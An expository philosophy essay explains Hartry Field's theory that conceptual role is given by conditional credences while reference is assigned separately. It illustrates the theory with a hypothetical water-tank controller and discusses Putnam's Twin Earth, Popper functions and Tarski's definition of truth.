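# Conceptual role as conditional probability, with reference assigned separately: Hartry Field's theory and the goals of Bayesian agents

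## Background: role, reference and an agent's model of the world

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories on which a word or thought gets its meaning from how a person uses it, especially in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of "vixen", a concept someone grasps by being ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". The American philosopher Hartry Field proposed a probabilistic version in his 1977 paper *Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role*. For Field, a sentence's role in a person's thinking depends on that person's conditional degrees of belief, and a separate theory is needed to determine what the words in the sentence refer to.

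Field was writing about people, but engineers also build agents that have a probability model of their surroundings and act to bring about some condition stated in the model's terms. If conditional degrees of belief are one part of what a thought means, the probabilities inside such an agent might be one part of what its goal means. The other part, which thing in the world the goal is about, would have to come from something other than those probabilities. A very small agent is enough to illustrate this.

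### An agent that wants water in a tank

A hypothetical controller is mounted on the side of a storage tank. Its goal is for the sentence W, "the tank holds water", to be true. It can't inspect the contents, and its only sensor measures their clarity, reading either clear or cloudy. C is the sentence "the sensor reads clear".

The controller has a credence in each of these sentences. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* puts the axioms simply: no possibility gets a negative number, the numbers sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. Before any reading comes in, the controller's credence in W is 0.5. It also has conditional credences, which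 are degrees of belief in one thing on the supposition of another. Supposing that the tank holds water, its credence in a clear reading is 0.9 (silt sometimes clouds the water). Supposing that the tank holds something else, or nothing, its credence in a clear reading is 0.2. In symbols, P(W) = 0.5, P(C|W) = 0.9 and P(C|not-W) = 0.2. These three numbers fix the credence in every combination:

| | Clear reading (C) | Cloudy reading (not-C) | Total |
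|---|---|---|---|
| Water (W) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| No water (not-W) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The controller's credence in water supposing a clear reading follows from the table. The usual formula, which applies whenever P(C) is above zero, divides the credence in both together by the credence in the supposition:

P(W|C) = P(W and C) / P(C) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

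The controller has this conditional credence before the sensor reports anything. When a report arrives, the standard Bayesian rule for updating is conditionalization. Suppose the sensor reads clear. The controller drops its credence in both cloudy possibilities to zero, then scales up the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Its credence in clear with water goes from 0.45 to 0.82, and its credence in clear with no water from 0.10 to 0.18. Water remains four and a half times as likely as no water among the clear-reading possibilities. If the sensor had read cloudy, the same procedure would have lowered the credence in W to 0.05/0.45, about 0.11. So an agent has a conditional credence at a single moment, while conditionalization is a rule for getting from one moment to the next, and an agent could have the conditional credence but fail to follow the rule.

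A world model is an agent's probabilistic account of what states the world might be in, how the agent's actions change those states, and how the states produce its observations. Here the state is what the tank contains, and the sensor figures 0.9 and 0.2 describe how the contents produce observations. The controller can take one action, which is to flush the tank and refill it from the mains. Its credence that the tank holds water after a refill is 0.95, whatever the tank held before.

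The contents of the tank are a latent variable in this model, which means the agent never observes them directly and infers them from what it does observe. Even after a clear reading, the controller's probability for W is only 0.82. Everything it learns about W comes through the sensor and the model. The word "water" doesn't affect how the machine runs either, since an engineer could relabel W as "variable 17" throughout without changing any number or action.

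The last part of the example is the controller's goal. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, though "wants" here doesn't imply that the controller feels anything. The controller's utility is 1 if W is true and 0 if W is false, minus 0.2 if it orders a refill. It picks the action with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by its credences. Refilling has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. The expected utility of leaving the tank alone equals the current credence in W. That credence is 0.5 before any reading, so the controller refills. It is 0.82 after a clear reading, so the controller leaves the tank alone, and 0.11 after a cloudy one, so it refills. The utility of 1 attaches to W, not to C, so a clear reading raises the controller's expected utility only because it is evidence of water.

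### Twin Earth

All this may not settle what the controller's goal is about. Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) contains the best-known argument that what a person is thinking depends on more than what is going on inside them, though most people would at first assume otherwise about their own thoughts.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is very much like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell the two apart. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to find the difference. We may suppose that Oscar, who lived on Earth then, and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Putnam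 holds that Oscar's word "water" nonetheless applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, just as the two words did two centuries later. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because what a word applies to does not depend on the speaker's psychological state alone.

He supports the verdict with an account of how words for natural kinds work. When someone points at a glass and calls the stuff "water", the word covers whatever is the same liquid as that sample. Scientists may take a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid. A speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point from words to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. If Oscar's counterpart has never had any dealings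 with water, it is hard to see how he could believe that water is wet.

People are mostly water, so nobody on a planet of XYZ could be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other examples, such as a planet with aluminium and molybdenum switched, avoid this problem. The controller also avoids it, as long as we build it without any water. Suppose a perfect copy of the controller, with the same circuits and history of readings, runs a tank on Twin Earth. It has credence 0.5 in its sentence W, and 0.82 after a clear reading, and its utilities are the same 1 and 0. It orders refills on exactly the same occasions, but the mains fill its tank with XYZ.

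A goal's *target* is the thing in the world that the goal is directed at, and whether the agent meets its goal depends on the state of that thing. If Putnam's verdict carries over, the first controller's target is H2O in its tank and the copy's is XYZ in its own. Each can meet its goal at home. But if someone moves the first controller to Twin Earth and connects it to a tank there, it will take a clear reading, go to 0.82 and take no further action, even though the tank contains no water.

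The verdict may not carry over to the controller. Some philosophers reject it even for people. Eddy Zemach objected that in 1750 no amount of pointing at samples would have singled out H2O, so Putnam had merely stipulated the result. When experimental philosophers tried such cases on people, they got conflicting intuitions. The controller raises a further doubt, because Putnam's account relies on speakers intending "water" to cover whatever is the same liquid as the sample, and nothing among the controller's numbers corresponds to that intention. The two machines' identical credences are equally compatible with two readings. Either the controllers want different liquids, or both want some clear liquid of the sort that comes out of the mains, and either liquid would do. Something other than the credences would have to make one of these readings correct.

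### Narrow and wide content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines a narrow content of a mental state as one that the individual's intrinsic properties completely determine, so any exact duplicate must share it, whatever its surroundings. Wide (or "broad") content also depends on the surroundings. On Putnam's view, the two controllers' sentences W have different wide contents, since one is about water and the other about XYZ. Any content the sentences share because the controllers are duplicates is narrow.

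Two sentences can also have the same wide content but different roles. Suppose the first controller has another sentence, H, "the tank holds H2O", which it connects with a chemical probe and which its model treats as independent of W. Water is H2O, so W and H have the same wide content. But a clear reading moves the credence in W to 0.82 and doesn't change the credence in H, and the controller has a utility for W and none for H. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, makes the same point about people with "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates". Someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man may believe the first sentence, but he can't use the second.

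Philosophers disagree about whether we need both notions. Burge and Robert Stalnaker doubt that narrow content is of much use. Gabriel Segal and Tim Crane think the examples fail to show that any content is wide. Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted using concepts of kinds that don't exist, such as phlogiston, with nothing in the environment to supply the content. Two-factor theorists accept both narrow and wide content.

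### The two-factor idea

A two-factor theory assigns every sentence in an agent's thinking a role factor and a reference factor. The role factor is inside the head, and is the part the sentence plays in inference and decision, between sensory input and behavioural output. The reference factor is the relation between the sentence and whatever in the world makes it true or false. Block describes the theory as a joint claim about each sentence's conceptual role and its truth conditions. He lists Field, McGinn and Brian Loar as holding versions close to the one he favours, though they differed over the details. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes a theory with a narrow "psychological" content and a wide "social" one. The felt quality of experience is fundamental to the narrow content in that theory, and nothing in the controller corresponds to it. Block declined to adopt Field's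 version, partly because it defines roles by conditional probabilities and not directly by causes.

Block argues that meaning has two factors, one in the head and one that relates thoughts to the world. The first is needed to explain behavior. Suppose Block's trousers are on fire and he is standing by a swimming pool. He thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps in. His duplicate on Twin Earth, beside a pool of XYZ, has a thought he would express in the same words, and he jumps in too. It would be odd to explain the two jumps by unrelated thoughts, so the explanation of both must include some aspect of meaning that the twins share. The second factor is needed because thoughts are also true or false, and what is in the head doesn't always determine which. Suppose that teenagers on both planets think "Michael Jackson struts", but the Twin Earth star can't strut and leaves it to a stuntman.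 The thought is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth, although nothing relevant differs between the teenagers' heads.

Some philosophers reject the explanatory half of this argument. Burge replies that we often classify causes by their normal surroundings. For example, we would distinguish a heart from an organ for pumping waste even if a surgeon could swap one for the other. Jerry Fodor, who had argued in 1987 that the causes of behaviour must be intrinsic to the agent, later gave up the idea that narrow content matters for psychology. But Block seems to me to be right about the controller. We can fully explain why it orders a refill by citing a few credences, two utilities and a cost, without mentioning H2O. We can't work out from the calculation which liquid the order will bring, or whether that liquid satisfies the goal.

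Gilbert Harman proposed a one-factor theory in which conceptual roles extend into the world, so that the role of "red" includes the perception of red things. On that view, the role of W includes the mains and the liquid in them. Block answers that the part of such a role inside the skin is his role factor, and that the part outside looks like an ordinary theory of reference under another name. I think Block is right about the controller, because a one-factor theorist would still have to say which of W's many outside connections determines what it refers to. The sensor, for example, connects W to both the liquid and clarity.

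Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", which is to take away a thought's relations to the world and assume that what remains is still meaning. Block is happy to call the remainder a determinant of meaning instead. The label matters less than what the remainder contains, which we can check for an agent like the controller. Do the controller's credences supply the role factor of its goal, or does that factor need something more, such as the utilities? If we knew all of its credences, what would we still not know about the goal's target?

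## Field's definition of conceptual role by conditional probability

Whether the controller's credences supply the role factor of its goal depends on what a role is. Field's 1977 paper defines this exactly, and the formal half of the paper does so without using the notion of truth.

Logicians usually explain "and" and "not" in terms of truth. "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are. If the role factor relied on this explanation, it would depend partly on the relation between sentences and the world, which the reference factor is supposed to cover. Field shows that a thinker's credences can supply the roles of words like "and" and "not" on their own. He disagreed with Harman, who thought that a theory of truth does little more than supply those roles. If we still need truth, we need it for some other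 purpose, which for Field is to relate thoughts to the world.

### Logic from credences

The idea of basing logic on probability is older than Field's paper. The dissertation *Absolute Comparative Probabilistic Semantics* traces it from the philosopher Karl Popper through Robert Stalnaker and William Harper to Field, and then to Kent Bendall and Hugues Leblanc. Field's system belongs to this family, and Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, gives a compact set of axioms for it. They take conditional credence as basic, so that P(A|S) is a number for every pair of sentences A and S and nobody has to divide anything to get it:

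1. P(A|S) is never negative.
2. P(A|A) = 1.
3. P(not-A|S) = 1 − P(A|S), unless P(not-S|S) = 1.
4. If P(A|B) = 1 and P(B|A) = 1, then P(S|A) = P(S|B).
5. P(A and B|S) = P(B and A|S).
6. P(A and B|S) = P(A|S) × P(B|A and S).

The exception in axiom 3 is for absurd suppositions, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", which the agent rejects even while supposing them. Partly for convenience, Stalnaker stipulates that every sentence has credence 1 on an absurd supposition. Philosophers call functions of this kind Popper functions, although Popper's own list had a further axiom to exclude the degenerate function that gives 1 to everything. The ordinary credence P(A) is the credence in A on the supposition of a tautology, such as "if it is raining, it is raining".

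Axiom 6 gives "and" most of its role. In a truth table, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the value of "A and B" is the value of A times the value of B. This rule doesn't generally work for credences. The controller's credence in W is 0.5 and its credence in C is 0.55. Their product is 0.275, but its credence in "W and C" is 0.45, which is P(W) times P(C|W), or 0.5 × 0.9. So the credence in a conjunction depends on how the agent connects the two parts, which its conditional credences describe.

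We can also define validity without truth. An argument from A to B is valid if no Popper function gives A credence 1 and B a lower credence on the same supposition. By this definition, the argument from "A and B" to A is valid. If P(A and B|S) is 1, the two numbers on the right of axiom 6 multiply to 1. The axioms don't allow a credence above 1, so both numbers must be 1, and one of them is P(A|S). The argument from A to "A and B" is invalid because, on the supposition W, the controller's credence in W is 1 but its credence in "W and C" is only 0.9. Field proved that classical logic is sound and complete on a probabilistic semantics, so the arguments that are valid by this definition are exactly the classically valid ones.

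Stalnaker uses betting to explain why anyone's credences should obey these axioms. A conditional bet on W given C is cancelled if the sensor reads cloudy. Suppose someone with the controller's credences wants a ticket that pays 1 if the reading is clear and the tank holds water, nothing if the reading is clear and it doesn't, and refunds its price if the reading is cloudy. She can get the same payoffs from two ordinary bets. One pays 1 if the reading is clear and the tank holds water, and is worth 0.45 to her. The other pays 0.82 if the reading is cloudy, and is worth 0.82 × 0.45, or about 0.37. Together they cost 0.82, so a cloudy reading gives her all her money back, as the refund would. The ticket must therefore also be worth 0.82 to her, which is P(W|C). If she set a different price on it, a bookmaker could trade the ticket against the two bets and take money from her whatever happened.

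Stalnaker proves a more general result. He asks whether the agent, having learned some supposition, would accept a set of bets on which she might lose and could not win. Given his stipulation about absurd suppositions, the functions that keep her from accepting such bets, whatever the supposition, are exactly those that satisfy the six axioms.

Field can use this betting argument and still keep conceptual role separate from reference. The argument seems to reintroduce truth, since a bet on a sentence pays out if the sentence is true, and Stalnaker states his condition in terms of which sentences are true in which possible situations. But the terms of a particular bet needn't mention truth. For example, a ticket on W pays if the tank holds water. We need the word "true" only to generalise about all bets, and that doesn't require a theory of which liquid "water" stands for.

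Seager (1983), in *Probabilistic Semantics, Identity and Belief*, points out that people who build these systems choose the axioms with a particular language, and an adequate semantics for it, in mind. It is therefore unsurprising that the axioms yield classical logic, and this formal result gives us no independent reason to reason classically. Field's theory of meaning doesn't need such a reason, because it requires only a description, in terms of credences, of how a classical reasoner uses "and" and "not", which the axioms provide.

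### Names and quantifiers

The six axioms cover "and" and "not", from which we can define "or" and "if". Field's system also covers names and the quantifiers "every" and "some". Suppose the controller looks after several tanks, named tank 1, tank 2 and so on. Its credence that every tank holds water can't be higher than its credence that tanks 1 and 2 do, or that tanks 1, 2 and 3 do, and so on. The simplest rule for "every" sets the credence at the greatest lower bound of these numbers, which is the highest value that isn't above any of them. With three independent tanks at 0.5 each, the result is 0.125. With an endless row of such tanks, it is 0. If the tanks all fill from one main, so that either all hold water or none does, the result is 0.5 however many there are. We can define "some" from "every" and "not", because "some tank holds water" means that not every tank fails to hold water.

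The rule can give the wrong credence if some things have no names. Suppose a controller has names for two independent tanks and suspects that there is a third. The rule would give it credence 0.25 that every tank holds water, ignoring the possible third tank. The remedy is to add new names for arbitrary objects to the language and apply the rule in the larger language. Field takes a similar approach, which stays close to the ordinary reading of "every tank" by including tanks without names. Leblanc and Roeper (1999) later worked out in detail which probability functions are adequate for the logic of names and quantifiers.

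Block takes the conceptual role of a word to be what it contributes to the roles of sentences. On that principle, two names have the same role for someone if she could swap one for the other in any sentence without changing any of her conditional credences.

### When two sentences have the same role

On Field's definition, two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person at a time if and only if P(A|S) = P(B|S) for every sentence S in her language. Field calls such sentences equipollent. The definition compares sentences within one person's thinking, and Field denied that conceptual role alone could determine whether two people mean the same thing.

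Two sentences can have equal credence but different roles. Let K be the sentence "this coin will land heads", about a fair coin that has nothing to do with the tank. Before any reading, the controller has credence 0.5 in both W and K. Conditional on a clear reading, its credence in W is 0.82 and its credence in K is still 0.5. So W and K have different roles, as we would expect, since W is about the tank and K is about the coin.

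Sameness of reference is not enough either, as we saw with W and H ("the tank holds H2O"). *Probability and Propositions* argues generally from cases like this, in which a person may think of one object in two ways and have different credences for each. It concludes that Bayesian theory cannot serve its purpose if we identify what someone believes by reference alone. If that is right, credences are a natural place to look for a role factor, because they already distinguish thoughts that reference does not.

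The definition mentions every sentence in the language, and there may be infinitely many. But if we define conditional credence as the usual ratio, P(A and S)/P(S), two suppositions are enough to test whether any two sentences with positive credence have the same role.

- Put A in the place of S. P(A|A) is 1, so P(B|A) is 1 as well. The agent is certain of B supposing A, and its credence in "A and not B" is 0.
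- Put B in the place of S. By the same reasoning P(A|B) is 1, and the credence in "B and not A" is 0.

The agent therefore gives credence 0 to both cases in which A and B differ in truth value, so it is certain that A holds if and only if B does. Conversely, if both cases have credence 0, then for any S with positive credence, P(A and S) and P(B and S) both equal P(A and B and S). Dividing by P(S) gives the same conditional probability for A as for B. So on the ratio definition, two sentences have the same role exactly when the agent is certain that they are equivalent.

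That is a coarse standard. If someone is completely certain that snow is white and that grass is green, she is also certain that snow is white if and only if grass is green, so the two sentences have the same role for her. The ratio formula can't separate them even with a supposition that should cast doubt on only one. For example, supposing that everything turns slightly blue in the cold and that the human eye corrects for it should cast doubt on whether snow is white but not on whether grass is green. But if she gives this supposition any positive credence, her credence in "snow is white" given the supposition is still 1. If she gives it none, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. So all the sentences she is certain of share one role, and all those she has completely ruled out share another.

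Popper functions were designed to handle suppositions with zero credence. Stalnaker thinks it is quite rational to be confident that Kennedy would have won the 1964 election if he had not been assassinated, even though we know he was. On Stalnaker's interpretation, the values of P(A|S) for a fixed S describe what a person's state of knowledge would be if she knew S. If S has positive credence, the axioms yield the ratio formula. If S has zero credence, her ordinary credences do not determine P(A|S), which can be any number from 0 to 1.

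The condition for sameness of role is then stricter. Suppose again that A and B have the same role, and let S be "A and not B". Given S, A and not-B each have credence 1 because both are part of what the agent supposes. B also has credence 1 because it has the same role as A. But axiom 3 requires the credences in B and not-B to sum to 1, and here they sum to 2. The exception in axiom 3 must therefore apply, so "A and not B" must be an absurd supposition for this agent. The same goes for "B and not A".

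Conversely, suppose both mismatches are absurd. An absurd sentence has credence 0 on every supposition that isn't itself absurd, so on those suppositions A and B are each exactly as probable as "A and B". On an absurd supposition, A and B both have credence 1, as every sentence does. So with Popper functions, two sentences have the same role exactly when the agent rules out any mismatch between them on every supposition it can coherently make, and being certain that they are equivalent is no longer enough.

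### An agent that is certain water is H2O

A rebuilt version of the controller is certain that W is true if and only if H is. It gives credence 0.5 to the tank holding both water and H2O, 0.5 to its holding neither, and 0 to its holding one without the other. It has also ruled out M, the sentence "the mains deliver XYZ". The table gives its conditional credences, with some made-up numbers for M.

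| Supposition | Credence in W (water) | Credence in H (H2O) | Credence in K (heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The sensor reads clear | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| The sensor reads cloudy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| The tank holds water | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The mains deliver XYZ (credence 0) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |

Under the ratio definition, the last row is undefined because every entry would be zero divided by zero. The columns for W and H agree in every other row, so the two sentences have the same conceptual role. If one engineer gives the controller the goal of making W true, and another gives a second machine with the same credences the goal of making H true, the two goals are the same as far as conceptual role is concerned.

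With a Popper function, the last row counts, so the two sentences have different roles. On the supposition that the mains deliver XYZ, this controller would still be confident that the tank held water but certain that it didn't hold H2O. It treats "water" roughly as a word for whatever the mains supply. Another controller could have the same numbers in every other row but a credence of 0 in W on the supposition M. It would be treating "water" as a word for H2O even on that supposition. If it also ruled out mismatches between W and H on every other coherent supposition, W and H would have the same role for it. So whether a Popper function distinguishes the two goals depends on the agent.

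The extra row also has a drawback, which is that nothing in a small machine that stores only a table of ordinary credences corresponds to it. An engineer would have to add those numbers. They wouldn't affect what the controller does now, since it multiplies anything that depends on M by a credence of zero. They would matter only if the controller learned something it had completely ruled out. On Stalnaker's interpretation there is a fact about what it would then believe, which is plausible enough for a person. But if the program stops when it has to divide by zero, there is no such fact, and using a Popper function would mean attributing to the machine a distinction it doesn't make.

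A simpler way to keep W and H apart is for the controller to be slightly uncertain that they are equivalent. If the controller had credence of one in a million in "the tank holds water but not H2O", the ratio formula would work on that supposition and would give W credence 1 and H credence 0. The roles would then differ, though no ordinary reading would reveal it. Oddly, because the definition allows only "same" and "different", the smallest doubt about an equivalence has the same effect on the verdict as complete ignorance of it.

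### Logical equivalence and the demands on the thinker

Neither way of defining conditional credence can distinguish logically equivalent sentences. If A and B are equivalent, then "A and not B" is a contradiction, and a contradiction is absurd for every agent whose credences obey the axioms. So A and B have the same role for every such agent. This is harmless for W and "it is not the case that the tank doesn't hold water", but harder to accept for W and a condition forty clauses long that takes an hour's work to prove equivalent to W. All theorems of logic also have the same role, so the theory can't represent someone who is unsure whether a complicated formula is a theorem. Field's definition fits an ideal thinker who, unlike real people and machines, never overlooks a logical consequence.

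Block asks whether conceptual role should describe an ideal thinker. He cites Harman's calculation of what a person would have to store in order to update by conditionalization. Thirty pieces of evidence, each true or false, combine in 2³⁰ ways, so she would need about a billion conditional probabilities. Nobody reasons like that, so the theory has to idealise. But if we describe actual reasoning, we may have to count the gambler's fallacy as part of what people mean by their words. Block doesn't choose between the two approaches. Four numbers fix all the controller's ordinary credences about the tank and the sensor, and it can handle them without mistakes, so it avoids the problem.

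Harman also objected that Field leaves no room for changing one's mind, since a Bayesian never gives up a claim and only moves from, say, a credence of 0.67 to one of 0.52. Block is not persuaded, because for a Bayesian a change of mind just is a change in credence. His own, better objection is that part of reasoning is thinking of new hypotheses, often by revising one that has failed, and conditionalization can only redistribute credence among hypotheses the thinker already has. The rebuilt controller could distinguish water from H2O on the supposition M because we had given it a sentence about XYZ. Without that sentence, or some other supposition on which W and H get different probabilities, it could not have drawn the distinction. Block concludes that the Bayesian account is incomplete, and this seems right for people. But an agent whose designer has fixed its list of hypotheses in advance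 never does the kind of thinking that the account leaves out.

### Identity, belief and vagueness

Seager describes the approach as an attempt to give sentences "belief conditions" instead of the truth conditions of ordinary semantics, with probability 1 taking the place of truth. His own paper takes up identity and belief. He credits Harper's dissertation with anticipating Field's system, and notes that Harper already included a symbol for identity. Identity and belief are hard to treat together. If you are certain that Cicero was Tully, and would be on any supposition, then "Cicero orates" and "Tully orates" should have the same role for you. But you may also know that Jones has never heard the name "Tully". You are then confident that Jones believes that Cicero orated and doubtful that Jones believes that Tully did. So the two names have different roles for you if we count sentences about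 what other people believe.

In work published from 2000 on, Field used credences to explain vagueness. Suppose Alfred is a borderline case of baldness. By classical logic, either he is bald or he isn't, yet it seems pointless to investigate which. As Dietz explains in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Field holds that to treat the question as having no definite answer is to have credences in "Alfred is bald" and "Alfred is not bald" that sum to less than 1. The difference between that sum and 1 is one's credence that the matter is indefinite. If both credences are 1/3, for example, the credence that the matter is indefinite is also 1/3. This means giving up axiom 3 for vague sentences.

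Dietz objects that nobody has explained what such credences would be. They can't be the prices of fair bets, because someone who sold a ticket on each sentence at 1/3, where each ticket pays 1 if its sentence is true, would collect 2/3 and have to pay out 1. Field replies, roughly, that betting makes no sense if no answer will ever be established, but as Dietz says, that applies equally to precise questions that nobody can ever settle. Dietz also shows that the two credences don't always determine someone's credence that a matter is indefinite, at least in the logic of "definitely" that Field prefers. In his example, a person has credence 0 in A, in B and in each of their negations, yet she is certain that A is indefinite and has credence 0 that B is. This can happen if it is vague whether B is vague. A stronger logic would exclude the example, but only by denying that it is ever vague whether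 something is vague.

These objections count more against the later theory than against the 1977 definition. The earlier definition uses classical credences, so the betting argument supports it. It also compares two sentences under every supposition, not just by their credences and those of their negations, so Dietz's example gives no reason to say that A and B have the same role.

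## Reference as the second factor, and Field's later change of mind

The 1977 definition doesn't connect the controller's sentence W to a particular liquid. Field had already discussed that connection, reference, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (Field 1972). He explained how the truth of a sentence depends on what its words refer to, and argued that reference itself still needed a physical explanation. He later decided that it didn't, which affects what we can say about the target of a goal.

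### From words to truth conditions

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language. Field's version starts from the simplest words. A name denotes a thing, and a predicate applies to some things and not others. Field calls both relations "primitive denotation". Given the primitive denotation of every word, a few rules determine which sentences are true.

W is the sentence "the tank holds water". We can treat "the tank" as a name of a vessel, "water" as a name of a liquid, and "holds" as a predicate that applies to pairs of things. (Field's sample language has only one-place predicates, but the extension is routine.) The rules are then:

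1. A sentence with "holds" between two names is true if and only if each name denotes something and "holds" applies to that pair.
2. "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
3. "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
4. "Every x is such that x holds water" is true if and only if "x holds water" is true whatever object we let x stand for.

Suppose that "the tank" denotes the vessel the controller sits on, "water" denotes H2O, and "holds" applies to a vessel and a liquid when the liquid is inside the vessel. The first rule then gives W's truth condition, which is that W is true if and only if H2O is inside that vessel. If "water" denotes XYZ instead, the same rules make W true if and only if XYZ is inside the vessel. The fourth rule treats x as a temporary name, so it covers tanks that have no names.

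The rules use the word "denotes" without defining it, and Tarski wanted a definition of truth that used no such word. He got one by translating each name. For German, his definition amounts to a list: a name N denotes an object a if and only if N is "Frankreich" and a is France, or N is "Deutschland" and a is Germany, and so on through the vocabulary. Tarski thought definitions like this made talk of truth and denotation scientifically respectable. Field thought the list was correct but did not explain denotation.

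### What a list of references leaves out

Field compares the list to a definition of valence. The valence of an element is a number representing how it combines with others. Potassium has +1 and sulphur −2, so two atoms of potassium combine with one of sulphur. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by listing every element with its number. The list would have been accurate, but nobody would have accepted it as an explanation of valence in physical terms. That explanation came in the twentieth century, when scientists traced valence to the structure of atoms. By Tarski's standard, Field adds, we could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch with her victims, provided that witches cast only finitely many spells.

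The list also needs revising whenever someone coins a word, and it can't handle a name like "John", which different speakers use for different people. Field's rules can, because they apply to a particular use of a sentence and leave it to a separate theory to explain whom the speaker meant. The list also doesn't specify what a word would have denoted if people had used it differently. This is a problem for the controller, because we could write "'water' denotes H2O" on a list for the first machine and "'water' denotes XYZ" on a list for its copy, but neither list would explain why it was the right one for that machine.

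Field's demand for more rests on physicalism, the view that chemical, biological, psychological and semantic facts can all in principle be explained by physical facts. He regards it as a well-supported empirical hypothesis, not something philosophers can prove. In his example, a woman has two sons, only one of whom has haemophilia. Geneticists conclude that one ovum carried a gene the other lacked, and a physicalist expects to find a physical difference between the ova. By the same reasoning, if one controller's W is about H2O and its copy's is about XYZ, there must be a physical difference between the cases. The machines are exact duplicates, so the difference must lie in their surroundings or their history.

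In 1972 Saul Kripke had the most promising suggestion about what such differences might be. On a causal theory of the kind he proposed, our word "Cicero" denotes Cicero because people who knew him used the name and passed it down to us. "Muon" applies to muons because muons caused the evidence that physicists had, and the rest of us got the word from them. Field doubted that causes alone could explain denotation, but he thought that some such theory had to be possible if physicalists were to go on using the word "denotes".

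Field argues that we need a physical account of reference because our own theory of the world has no place for a non-physical connection between words and things. Without such an account, "our conceptual scheme breaks down from the inside." A follower of W. V. Quine might reply that "'water' denotes water" is already clear enough, and that we can't step outside our own theories to attach words to the world. Field agrees that we can't, but his argument doesn't require us to. Valence and genes were also clear notions long before anyone explained them physically, and they still needed an explanation.

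McDowell (1978), in *Physicalism and primitive denotation*, objected to the demand for a separate physical account of each word's reference. He held that we test a semantic theory against the facts about whole sentences and how speakers use them, and that we assign words whatever references give the right results for those sentences. If he is right, we should first ask when it makes sense to interpret W as being about water in the tank, and the denotation of "water" will follow from the answer.

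### A relation to an internal sentence

Field extended his account to thought in *Mental Representation* (1978), which is about what he calls Brentano's problem, after the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. As Moran (1996) recounts, Field describes the problem as one of giving a materialist account of belief, desire and similar states. These states appear to relate people to propositions, which aren't physical or even linguistic, so it is hard to see how a brain could be related to one.

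Field's solution is to divide the relation in two. Someone believes that the tank holds water if she has a certain relation to a sentence in her internal system of representation, and that sentence means that the tank holds water. The first part belongs to psychology and concerns how she stores the sentence and what it leads her to infer and do, which we can describe without mentioning what the sentence means. The second part belongs to semantics, where Field can use his rules for truth together with a physical theory of denotation.

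The same division applies to the controller. It has a credence of 0.82 in W after a clear reading, and W has a meaning. The controller's goal also has two parts, the utility of 1 that it attaches to W and W's truth condition, which is what has to happen for the machine to meet the goal.

The first part is enough to explain what the controller does, so Field includes truth conditions in the theory for two other reasons.

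We need reference partly because we learn about the world from what other people believe. In the 1972 paper's example, a friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow on the ground. We would have thought this very unlikely, but he "knows snow when he sees it" and has no reason to lie. So we conclude that he probably said something true, and therefore that there was probably a foot of snow in Alabama. An engineer can use the controller in the same way. Suppose its model is accurate and the display shows 0.82 for W. About 82 of every hundred tanks with that display hold water, so she can adopt 0.82 as her own credence that the tank holds water. But to do this she has to know that W is true if and only if the tank holds water. She would have to draw a different conclusion from the same display on the Twin Earth copy.

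The other reason is that agents often succeed. The controller's credences and utilities explain why it orders a refill, but not why the tank then has water in it. To explain that, we have to add that refilling from the mains does bring water, as the controller's model predicts. Likewise, agents with very different goals usually get what they want when they act on true beliefs about how to get it. Field took this to be a genuine explanation, and so thought that truth must be a property with a physical basis.

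### Why neither factor gives us the other

If the controller's conditional credences determined what W is about, Field could have dispensed with a separate theory of reference. The argument that they don't has three premises:

1. W's role consists of the controller's conditional credences.
2. The copy on Twin Earth has the same conditional credences involving its own sentence W.
3. The first controller's W is about H2O, and the copy's W is about XYZ.

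It follows that role doesn't determine reference. The first premise is Field's definition and the second is stipulated in the story, so a critic has to dispute the third. As we saw, some philosophers do, and that premise is less secure for the controller than for people.

Field's discussion of Bertrand Russell suggests another argument, which doesn't rely on intuitions about Twin Earth. Russell thought that a name refers by way of a description, as "Cicero" might refer to whoever denounced Catiline. Suppose W's role similarly links "water" to the description "the liquid that the mains supply". This determines a liquid only if "mains" and "supply" already refer to something. We can link those words to further descriptions, but we can't do this forever, and if the descriptions form a circle, they never connect any of the words to things in the world. Russell's solution was that some basic words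 refer directly to things with which we are acquainted. Conditional credences relate sentences only to one another, so no number of them can provide this relation between a word and a thing.

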